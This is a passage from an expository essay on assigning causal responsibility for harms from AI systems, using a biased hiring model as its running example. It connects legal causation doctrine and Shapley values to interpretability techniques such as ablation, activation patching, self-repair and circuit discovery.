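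*AUDITA*, which builds these definitions into an auditing tool, points out that the degrees are not shares of the blame and need not sum to one. When two components are both needed, each has degree 1, for a total of 2. The degrees of eleven unanimous votes add up to 11/6. The degrees also ignore size. In one of Halpern's examples, a voter with one vote has degree 1/2 even though an ally has a thousand, provided the ally could have split them. Halpern calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests variants that weight the variables or count the ways a cause could become decisive.

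### One event and a rate of events

So far the outcome has been one applicant's rejection, but the employer in the original example found a higher rejection rate among older applicants. Philosophers distinguish actual causation, which concerns particular events, from type causation, which concerns general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A rejection rate for a given system and group of applicants lies somewhere between the two, since it summarizes many particular events.

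Liability may depend on whether a component caused a particular outcome or on whether it raised the rate of such outcomes across a group. A person who sues for negligence normally has to connect the defendant's conduct to one injury, while a disparate-impact claim concerns a whole group. Evidence for one may not establish the other. Suppose an employer using a faulty scoring model rejects 30 of every 100 older applicants, and would have rejected 10 with a sound model. The fault adds 20 rejections per 100. If the fault never spared anyone a rejection, each of the 30 has a two-in-three chance of having lost an interview because of it, but the rates don't show which 20 did.

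Wright criticized economists for blurring this distinction by calling anything that raises the probability of harm a "probabilistic cause". Showing that a condition raised the risk does not prove that it produced the result, and courts expect a plaintiff to rule out other plausible explanations. In the hiring system, replaying each of the 30 résumés through a sound model could often settle whether the original model produced the result.

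A component can also cause an outcome even when correcting that component would not change it. In the preemption case, the low score causes every rejection below the cutoff, but if the assistant would have rejected exactly the same people, correcting the scores would not change the rejection rate.

### Thirty harmful outputs, divided three ways

The difference between causing a rate and sharing in it is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a system has two components, A and B, and produces 30 harmful outputs per 100 runs. With harmless substitutes for both, it produces none. Write v(AB) for the count with both present, v(A) and v(B) for the counts with only one, and v(none) for the count with neither. Knowing that v(AB) = 30 and v(none) = 0 doesn't tell us what either component does alone. Here are three possibilities:

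| Case | A alone | B alone | Both | Fall if A is removed | Shapley value of A | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separable | 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Joint | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 15 | +30 |
| Redundant | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 15 | −30 |

A and B are interchangeable in each case, so the figures for A also apply to B. Removing either component eliminates half the harm if the causes are separable, all of it if they work only jointly, and none of it if they are redundant. In the joint case, an investigator who removed each component in turn could blame each for all 30 outputs.

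The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, is 15 in every case. It is a component's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which someone could add the components. With two components there are only two orders. A comes first and adds v(A) − v(none), or it comes second and adds v(AB) − v(B):

Shapley value of A = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)]

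This is half of 15 plus half of 15 in the separable case, half of 0 plus half of 30 in the joint case, and half of 30 plus half of 0 in the redundant case.

The information that the average loses is in the interaction term:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction measures how far the combined effect is above or below the sum of the separate effects. The fall from removing A equals its Shapley value plus half the interaction, which gives 15 + 0, 15 + 15 and 15 − 15 in the three cases. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two components, and this split can be calculated whether or not the interaction belongs to either of them. A report that A and B are each responsible for 15 harmful outputs is therefore no evidence that their effects were separable.

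### What the Shapley value is good for

The main defense of the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies four principles of fairness, usually called axioms, as Shapley proved. The shares add up to the whole amount, here 30. Two components that contribute equally to every combination receive equal shares, and a component that never contributes anything receives zero. If the total consists of two kinds of harm, a component's share of the total is the sum of its shares of each kind.

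This argument is strong when people have to divide something. If two vendors must split a $30,000 bill and neither can show that the other contributed more, equal shares are easy to defend. Courts sometimes divide liability without tracing each injury to its source. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co.* (1989), New York's highest court held makers of the drug DES liable in proportion to their share of the market. A manufacturer could not avoid liability even by proving that it had not caused a particular plaintiff's injury, because that would have upset the division. Wright and Puppe regard this as second-best justice for situations where causation is generally impossible to prove.

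But the axioms specify how to divide a total, and an engineer needs to know how the system produced it. In the example, the first two axioms are enough to give A and B 15 each, because the shares must add up to 30 and the two components are interchangeable. They would still get 15 each if each component alone produced 7 harmful outputs, or 22. So an engineer who knows only that A's share is 15 can't predict whether removing A will eliminate half the harm, all of it or none.

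When there are two components, an auditor can avoid this problem by also reporting the interaction. This requires no extra runs, because calculating the Shapley value exactly already requires all four counts. With ten components there are 1,024 combinations, and interactions can involve three or more components at a time, so in practice an auditor may have to estimate from a sample of combinations.

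Even when the interaction is zero, the components may not be separable as causes in individual cases. Suppose each run concerns a different applicant. For 15 of the 30 rejected applicants, A and B were both needed, and for the other 15 either would have been enough. A alone then rejects 15 people, B alone rejects the same 15, and both together reject 30. These counts match the separable row of the table. The components are separable as causes of the rate, but no applicant's rejection was due to A rather than B. To discover this, the auditor has to compare the four results for each applicant instead of the four totals.

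### Causing harm and being at fault

Even if we knew every cause of a rejection, we would still not know who is at fault. Wright separates three questions in the law of civil wrongs: whether the defendant behaved wrongfully, whether the wrongful aspect of that behavior contributed to the injury, and whether some principle nevertheless limits the defendant's liability. Only the second question is about causation. Wright illustrates the difference with the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls because a horseshoe nail is missing. If the kingdom would have survived with the nail, its absence was a cause of the fall, even though it would be odd to hold the blacksmith responsible.

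Likewise, the parser that correctly extracts a graduation year helps cause the low score, even though it did what its makers designed it to do and their design may have been reasonable. Conversely, a vendor may have carelessly skipped a safety test that would have found nothing, in which case skipping it did not affect the outcome.

After a court has found causation, limits on liability can also raise a question much like the but-for test. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limitation, which applies when the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway from a cause for which nobody is legally responsible. Suppose the scoring model unfairly marks down an applicant who also lacks a license the job legally requires. Under NESS, the low score can be a cause of the rejection, but the employer may still owe her nothing for the lost job because she would not have gotten it without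 the license.

Fault often depends on knowledge, too. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, averaged over the situations they thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has degree of blame 1/10.

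They add that a court may care less about what a person believed than about what they should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effects is blameless if judged by their own beliefs, but bears considerable blame if judged by what a competent doctor would know. An employer that never compared how its system treated older and younger applicants could face the same argument, and its ignorance would be a defense only if it had no duty to check.

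## What removing or replacing a part of a model shows

The but-for test and the Halpern–Pearl definition both depend on what would have happened if a component had been different. An engineer can test this inside a model by ablating the component, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with a neutral value, and then measuring what changes.

Removing a part of a model always means replacing it with something. Later layers take the residual stream as input, so an engineer who removes an attention head has to choose what to substitute for its output, even if the substitute is only zeros. That choice can change whether the harmful behavior is attributed to the head.

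### Choosing a replacement

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head in the scoring model tracks how long an applicant has worked. It writes a 6 for long careers and a 4 for short ones, and half the applicants have each. Every unit it writes lowers the score by 10 points. An applicant with a long career missed the cutoff for an interview by 15 points. Whether the head was a but-for cause of her rejection depends on the replacement:

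| Replacement | Value used | Rise in her score | Does she reach the cutoff? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Zero | 0 | 60 | Yes |
| Mean | 5 | 10 | No |
| Resample | 6 or 4 | 0 or 20 | Half the time |
| Matched résumé | 4 | 20 | Yes |

Zero ablation raises her score by 60 points, but 40 of those points are unrelated to her long career, because the head outputs at least a 4 for everyone. It tests a model in which this head contributes nothing, and the other parts were not trained to work without it. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of inputs, so it tests a model in which her career counts as average. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another input picked at random, which half the time is another résumé with a long career. Counterfactual ablation, in the last row, uses the head's output on a résumé that matches hers except in length of career. It comes closest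 to the comparison a court makes when it imagines one thing corrected and everything else unchanged.

The choice of replacement value matters less for the gap between groups, because giving every applicant the same value, whether 0 or 5, removes the 20-point difference between applicants with long and short careers.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used mean ablation to study how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" as the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives someone a drink. They considered zero an arbitrary value, since later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three different names. In the original sentences one name always appears twice, so an average over those would have kept the information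 that a name was repeated, which helps with the task. An auditor could easily make a similar mistake by averaging a head's output over older applicants only. That average would keep whatever the head outputs for all of them, and the auditor might then clear the head.

A replacement can make a model's output worse in two ways, according to Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Deletion removes information about the input that later parts needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later parts respond as if to a different input, or receive a combination they never met in training. Only deletion shows what the component was contributing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

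a* = the value of a that minimizes E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component held at a, L measures how far apart the two outputs are, and E is the average over inputs. Since a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about any of them. No other replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower average L, because the average for a random replacement is a weighted average of the values for individual constants, and no constant has a lower value than a*.

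In the invented example, if L is squared error, the best constant is 5, the same as the mean, because the score changes in proportion to the head's output. Real models generally don't behave this way. On the two-name sentences in GPT-2 Small, the damage from optimal ablation for the median component was 33.0 percent of the damage from mean ablation, 17.7 percent of that from resampling and 11.1 percent of that from zeroing. Optimal ablation had to do the least damage, because Li and Janson defined it that way, but the size of the difference shows that for a typical component, most of the damage measured with the usual methods came from the replacement. The methods also ranked components differently. Optimal ablation's ranking was the closest to counterfactual ablation's (a rank correlation of 0.907), and zero ablation's was the furthest from it (0.590).

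Optimal ablation can miss harm because it replaces a part's output with the value that best preserves what the model already does. A head that lowered every applicant's score by the same amount would show no effect under optimal ablation, mean ablation or resampling. Zero ablation would at least show that the head had some effect.

### Patching in two directions

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". An engineer copies one component's activity from that run into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

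An engineer can copy a component's activity in either direction between two runs, one on a résumé the model rejects and one on a matching résumé it accepts. Copying from the accepted run into the rejected run tests whether the component was necessary for the rejection. Copying from the rejected run into the accepted run tests whether the component is enough to cause a rejection when everything else is normal.

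Causal tracing is a form of replacement that restores some of a model's normal activity during a disrupted run. In the procedure described by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the researcher first adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject of a sentence. In one case, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activity at a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the probability returns.

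The two directions correspond to the counts in the earlier example of 30 harmful outputs. Let A be the component, and B everything else that differs between the two runs. Replacing A in the harmful run measures v(AB) − v(B), and adding A to the harmless run measures v(A) − v(none). If A and B cause harm only together, the first test gives 30 and the second gives 0. If they are redundant, so that either one alone causes the harm, the first gives 0 and the second gives 30. An investigator who patches in only one direction will miss one of these two kinds of cause. The average of the two results is A's Shapley value, and the first minus the second is the interaction between A and B.

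### When other parts make up for the one removed

Even with a well-chosen replacement, the rest of the model may respond to the change. Wang and colleagues traced the two-name task to 26 attention heads, including three "name movers" that copy the correct name to the end of the sentence. They measured performance as the gap between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The correct name led by 3.56 on average. When they knocked out all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5 percent because other heads now did the copying, a behavior researchers call self-repair. They selected the eight heads with the most direct influence on the output after the knockout and called them backup name movers.

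Self-repair can make an important component look minor. In an invented example, a head adds 2.0 units toward rejecting an applicant. When an engineer ablates it, a later component restores 1.4 of them, so the measured effect is 0.6. At least two different models could produce that result:

| | Head | Later component | Everything else | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Backup, intact | 2.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
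| Backup, head ablated | 0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Erasure, intact | 2.0 | −1.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Erasure, head ablated | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the first model, the later component acts only after the head is removed. In the second, it always cancels 70 percent of what the head writes, so removing the head leaves it nothing to cancel. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses the same proportions to explain erasure.

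Deleting the head lowers the total by 0.6 in both models, so that is the right number for an engineer who plans to delete it. Someone who wants to know what produced this rejection needs to tell the models apart. In the backup model, the head supplied 2.0 of the 5.0 units and the later component supplied none. In the erasure model, only 0.6 units of what the head wrote remained. The engineer can tell which model it is by measuring what the later component adds in the intact run.

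McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found both mechanisms in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a player was known for. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the answer. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more, and later multilayer perceptrons that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so self-repair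 must have some other source as well.

McGrath and colleagues asked whether the component responsible for the output is the layer that acted in the intact model or the parts that compensate when that layer is removed. They suggested that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, backup is a case of preemption, like the low score that keeps an application from reaching the assistant. The definition allows an investigator to hold the backup heads at their actual activity while changing the first head. If the outcome then changes, the first head is a cause, even if ordinary ablation would show no effect. Researchers already measure this in models and call it the "direct effect". It is 2.0 for both models in the table.

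Rushing and Nanda tested single heads on ordinary text, where earlier work had mostly used narrow tasks or removed whole layers. They replaced each head's output in Pythia-1B, an open language model, over a million tokens of its training text. Replacing many of the heads in later layers had less effect than their direct contributions implied, because other parts of the model compensated. They found similar behavior in other models. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, so no fixed correction will recover a head's true contribution. On some tokens the other parts overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

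Some of this repair happens because a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its logits. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for 30 percent of self-repair. How often the enlargement happens also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, zero ablation caused it every time, and resampling did so about 91 percent of the time.

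They conclude that ablation is an unreliable measure of how much a component contributes. It remains useful for finding components that may be responsible, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and will still stand out even if ablation greatly underestimates their effects. Dividing responsibility in proportion to ablation results is much harder to defend.

More recent models show something like erasure even without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), layers in the first two-thirds of the network tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added. On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the additions of neighboring layers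 averaged about −0.2. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed as training went on.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was responding to another by scaling a layer's output up or down before the next layer read it. The next layer counteracted larger outputs more strongly. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often added some of it back, especially early in the network. They caution that removal puts the model in states it never reaches in normal use, and that this restoration may have a separate cause. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer canceled some directions in the output almost entirely and strengthened others by about half.

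This erasure seems to be a normal part of how many models work, so a layer's direct contribution can overstate how much of its effect lasts. But it can't explain the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern.

### Removing many parts at once

If later parts compensate for missing ones, the effect of removing two components may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested how well simple addition works across a whole model. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), starts by setting a random 5 or 10 percent of a model's components to zero and recording the output for one input. After doing this many times, it fits a linear formula that gives each component a weight w:

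predicted output = b + the sum of w over all components left in place

Shah and colleagues applied the method to three image classifiers, which they divided into 2,306, 22,720 and 82,944 components. For each image they ran between 50,000 and 200,000 ablations, then tested the formula on random sets of components they had not used to fit it. Its predictions correlated highly with the actual outputs for all three models. The researchers note that there was no reason to expect this, because the components interact in complicated ways.

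The overall correlation does not show that the components are separable, because two components could interact strongly without affecting it much. An experiment that removes 5 percent of components at random removes both members of any given pair in only about one run in 400. An investigator who suspects a particular pair has to remove both together.

One of Shah and colleagues' comparisons also counts against separability. They tried a simpler method that removes each component alone and uses the resulting change as its weight. If the effects simply added up, these weights would exactly predict the effect of removing any combination of components. COAR predicted better in all three models, so a component's effect must depend partly on which others are missing. Each COAR weight is effectively an average over many combinations, so it has the same limitation as a Shapley value.

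Shah and colleagues add that setting a component's weights to zero does not really remove it, because doing so pushes the model's activity outside its normal range. COAR predicts the result of that disturbance.

### A patch that opens a new pathway

A suspected cause may be a direction in activation space, such as the one for length of career, instead of a whole head or layer. An engineer can patch a direction by changing only the activity along it. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can produce exactly the expected change in output through a direction the model was not using.

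They illustrated this with a network of three hidden units. The first and third units copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect and the output equals the input. An input of 1 gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5).

Suppose we now patch from the second run into the first, along a direction that combines the first two units equally. Only the first of these units differs between the runs, by 4, and the patch splits this difference equally between the two. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has used a difference in a unit that is disconnected from the output to activate a unit that is normally dormant, which makes it seem that the network stores its input along the patched direction.

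Makelov and colleagues searched one multilayer perceptron in GPT-2 Small for a direction that carried the order of the names in the two-name task. Patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7 percent. Two checks cast doubt on this result. The reduction was only 13.5 percent after they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, and patching the layer's entire activity raised the preference by 8 percent. The same kind of search in the residual stream found a direction that passed both checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, enough to make the model favor the wrong name on average, and the reductions in the two checks were 127.5 and 123.6 percent, respectively.

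Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and treat such results as facts about how networks represent information. They show that the third unit of the small network, which clearly carries the signal, also fails the first check. Without its disconnected part, the patch gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 if the remaining direction is left at its reduced length. If that direction is rescaled to full length, the patch gives 5, but so does the misleading direction. With or without rescaling, the check can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network.

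Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2 Small. The patch that reduced the preference by 46.7 percent changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. They note that a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually share a task, so one that consistently removes half the preference is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

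The two groups disagree more about the method than about the model. Wu and colleagues' own experiments also indicate that this perceptron carries hardly any information about the order of the names. For attribution, the most useful check is to patch the whole component with its activity from a real run. If that has no effect but patching one direction inside the component does, the result from the single direction shows what someone could make the model do, but it is poor evidence of what caused a past output. The check isn't conclusive, because two opposing directions within the component could cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to be common.

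### From the cause to the place to fix

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a direction can have nearly the same effect as editing a model's weights, so an edit could change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that played no part in recalling it. They offered this as an explanation for a puzzling result that Hase and colleagues had reported earlier in 2023.

Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, an open language model, could complete correctly. They used causal tracing to estimate how much each layer mattered for each fact. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, which slightly changes the weights of one multilayer perceptron. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with strong tracing results. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's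 default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Part of the explanation is that the edits nearly always worked. The average success score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. This is also why the result is important, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success can't show where the model stored the fact.

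Causal tracing results were more closely related to editing success when Hase and colleagues made the edit resemble the tracing test. In one variant, the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise in the subject, which is also what causal tracing measures. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than the tracing results did.

In the hiring system, then, an engineer could prove that a head caused the low scores without showing that it is the best place to intervene. If a vendor closes the age gap by editing one layer, that does not show the layer was at fault, because the edit may be suppressing a signal that begins in the parser. A court that treated a successful repair as proof of the cause could hold the wrong company responsible.

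Attribution can still guide repair when the test and the repair are the same operation. Shah and colleagues used COAR, which predicts the effect of setting components to zero, to choose which components to zero. Without further training, this corrected individual errors and made image classifiers harder to mislead with written words. An employer that plans to retrain its scoring model would need a different test, such as retraining a copy and running last year's résumés through it.

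## Whether a circuit inside a model can be identified as the cause

Testing one head or direction at a time can miss harm that several parts of a model produce together, so researchers also look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections thought to carry out a particular behavior. In the scoring model, a circuit might consist of a head that finds the earliest date on a résumé, another that carries the date forward, and some neurons that turn it into a lower score. Such a circuit would explain how the harm came about, provided no other circuit explains it equally well.

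### How researchers find circuits

Researchers first treat the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and an edge connects each component to any later one that reads its output from the residual stream. Wang and colleagues searched for the two-name circuit by hand. A program called ACDC automates such searches. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes ACDC as working backward from the output and ablating each edge in turn. If the output hardly changes, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit.

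The circuit that ACDC finds can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose edges A and B are redundant. If ACDC tests A first, removing A doesn't change the output because B is still there, so ACDC removes A and then has to keep B. If it tests B first, it removes B and keeps A. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that small differences in the inputs can also change which edges survive.

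Testing every edge separately is slow in a large model. Attribution-based methods instead estimate all the effects together from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as each activation changes:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × gradient

For the earlier head that wrote a 6 for long careers and a 4 for short ones, the gradient is −10, so the estimate is (4 − 6) × (−10), a rise of 20 points. The estimate is exact here because the score changes in proportion to the head's output, but in a real model it may be wrong. EAP-IG refines this method by averaging the gradient over several steps between the two activations. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna et al., 2024) found that circuits identified with EAP-IG reproduced model behavior better than those identified with the simpler method, although both methods selected many of the same components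 as earlier causal experiments.

Anthropic introduced a different approach, the attribution graph, in 2025. Its researchers trained transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate a multilayer perceptron. They replaced the perceptrons with transcoders to get a model made of features instead of neurons. For a single prompt, they then held the attention patterns fixed and added a correction for the transcoders' errors, so that the new model gave the same output as the original. Under these conditions the features affect one another linearly, so a program can calculate how much each contributes to the others and to the output, and drop the weak connections.

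The graph describes the replacement model on one prompt. It does not explain the corrections or why the attention heads attended where they did. To confirm that the original model works the same way, researchers have to change the corresponding activity in the original and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*, a LessWrong post, finds these tests reasonable when stated in ordinary language but sometimes misleading when formalized.

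Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit reproduces the model's behavior when researchers ablate everything outside it. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, uses this formula:

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is a measure of the behavior, M is the full model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. For the scoring model, m could be the difference in score between two résumés that are identical except for career length. If the difference is 20 points in the full model, 18 in the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 18/20, or 90 percent.

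Completeness requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the behavior, including backups. To test it, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and the full model, and check that both respond alike. A circuit with the three name movers but no backup heads could be faithful but would fail this test. Removing the name movers would leave that circuit with nothing to copy the name, whereas the backup heads in the full model would take over.

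Minimality requires every component in the circuit to be necessary. Redundant components would fail this test if researchers removed them one at a time, so Wang and colleagues counted a component as necessary if removing it mattered after they had removed some others. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility similarly allows other changes before testing whether a component is decisive.

An investigator who measured only faithfulness could clear a component that was also enough to cause the harm. If heads A and B each lower the score for long careers enough to cause a rejection on their own, a circuit containing only A can reproduce every rejection. The completeness test would show that B is missing.

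*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turned a similar set of requirements into statistical tests of whether a circuit matches the model's performance, whether removing it eliminates the ability, and whether it is free of redundant edges. The paper applied these tests to six published circuits. The two that researchers had deliberately built into models passed, but the four discovered in trained models met the requirements to varying degrees.

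### How the measurement changes the score

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's lead for the correct name. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. When they ablated the edges outside the circuit instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the model did. Scores fell when they replaced activity with values from another sentence instead of an average, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only those the circuit left out. Some combinations of these changes gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name.

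The circuit's score also depends on how researchers average the results. Suppose a model's lead for the correct name is 8 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 6 and 3. Wang and colleagues' method divides the circuit's average lead by the model's, which gives 4.5/4.5, or 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 300, for an average of 187.5 percent. The first method gives a perfect score even though the circuit matches the model on neither sentence. Miller and colleagues found this kind of variation between sentences in the real circuit. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

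Researchers also studied tiny transformers whose algorithms were known because a program had generated their weights. One of these models computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge in it carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. The edge appears necessary under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary when activity from another input is swapped in, because the position stays the same. Three discovery methods seemed to fail when researchers compared the circuits they found by swapping with a correct answer based on zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when the correct answer was based on the same kind of ablation as the search.

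Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit unless researchers also specify the ablation and the measure. Those choices depend on what they want to explain. To study how the scoring model treats career length, an employer should ablate with values from other résumés, because with zero ablation the circuit would also include the parts that recognize the document as a résumé.

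*MIB* makes comparisons fairer by testing every method on the same tasks and models. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes instead of one, and scores both how much of the full model's performance a circuit recovers and how far the circuit's behavior is from the full model's. The second score is useful because a circuit that reaches 150 percent of the full model's performance is a poor copy of it. According to Makou and colleagues, a version of EAP-IG did best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, found that combining several existing methods or dropping components with unstable effects could improve results.

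A circuit's high score on the benchmark doesn't rule out that other circuits would also score well. When researchers pick the best of many candidates, its score can also be inflated by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes reporting uncertainty estimates that stay valid while researchers keep searching.

### The case against a unique explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards pick out one explanation. They borrowed the statistical idea of identifiability: a quantity is identifiable if the available evidence is consistent with only one value for it. Their argument has four steps:

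1. A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and the places in the network where its steps occur. Two explanations of the same behavior, at the same level of detail, conflict if they differ in either respect.
2. Researchers accept an explanation if it meets certain standards. They may find a circuit that reproduces the outputs and then interpret its parts, or start with an algorithm and look for parts of the network that respond to interventions as its variables would.
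3. Many conflicting explanations can meet these standards perfectly.
4. Meeting the standards is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is the correct one.

Méloux and colleagues showed that conflicting explanations do pass, using networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

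Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning its neurons logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with their activity. There were an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total. They also tested two candidate algorithms by intervening on the network, and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly. Because both algorithms had perfect fits, they couldn't tell from these tests which one the network was using.

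Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect, because the search didn't require circuits to be minimal. Choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one explanation. As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

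A large language model differs greatly from these networks, and one experiment suggests that the difference could reduce the number of competing explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell with each added gate, up to four gates. A model that has to do many things may have less room for spare mechanisms. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to explain why.

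The circuit found in a language model depends on the details of the search. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) obtained many different circuits for the two-name task in GPT-2 Small by varying the settings of the discovery method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that substituting equivalent examples can also produce a substantially different circuit. Competent experts hired by an employer and a claimant could therefore find different circuits for the same age gap, perhaps with different components.

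### What causal abstraction can establish

Researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network rely on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the states and on the corresponding variables have matching effects.

For example, an investigator might suspect that the scoring model uses an algorithm that first checks whether a career is long and then lowers the score if it is. The investigator maps "long career" to a direction in the model's activity, runs the model on one résumé, and replaces the activity along that direction with its value from another résumé. If the investigator is right, the score should change as though only the career's length had changed. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps in which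 the model's output matches the algorithm's.

The definition doesn't limit how complicated the map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task can be a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for swaps of this kind. The proof assumes that:

- there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, which is true of text;
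- every layer keeps all the information about the input;
- every layer has some possible state that would lead to each output;
- the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the network's layers.

Informally, the argument is that if a layer keeps all the information about a résumé, a sufficiently complicated map can reconstruct the résumé and calculate any variable in the algorithm. After the swap, the map can produce activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Any algorithm can therefore be made to fit, but the map is then doing the calculation that the investigator attributes to the network.

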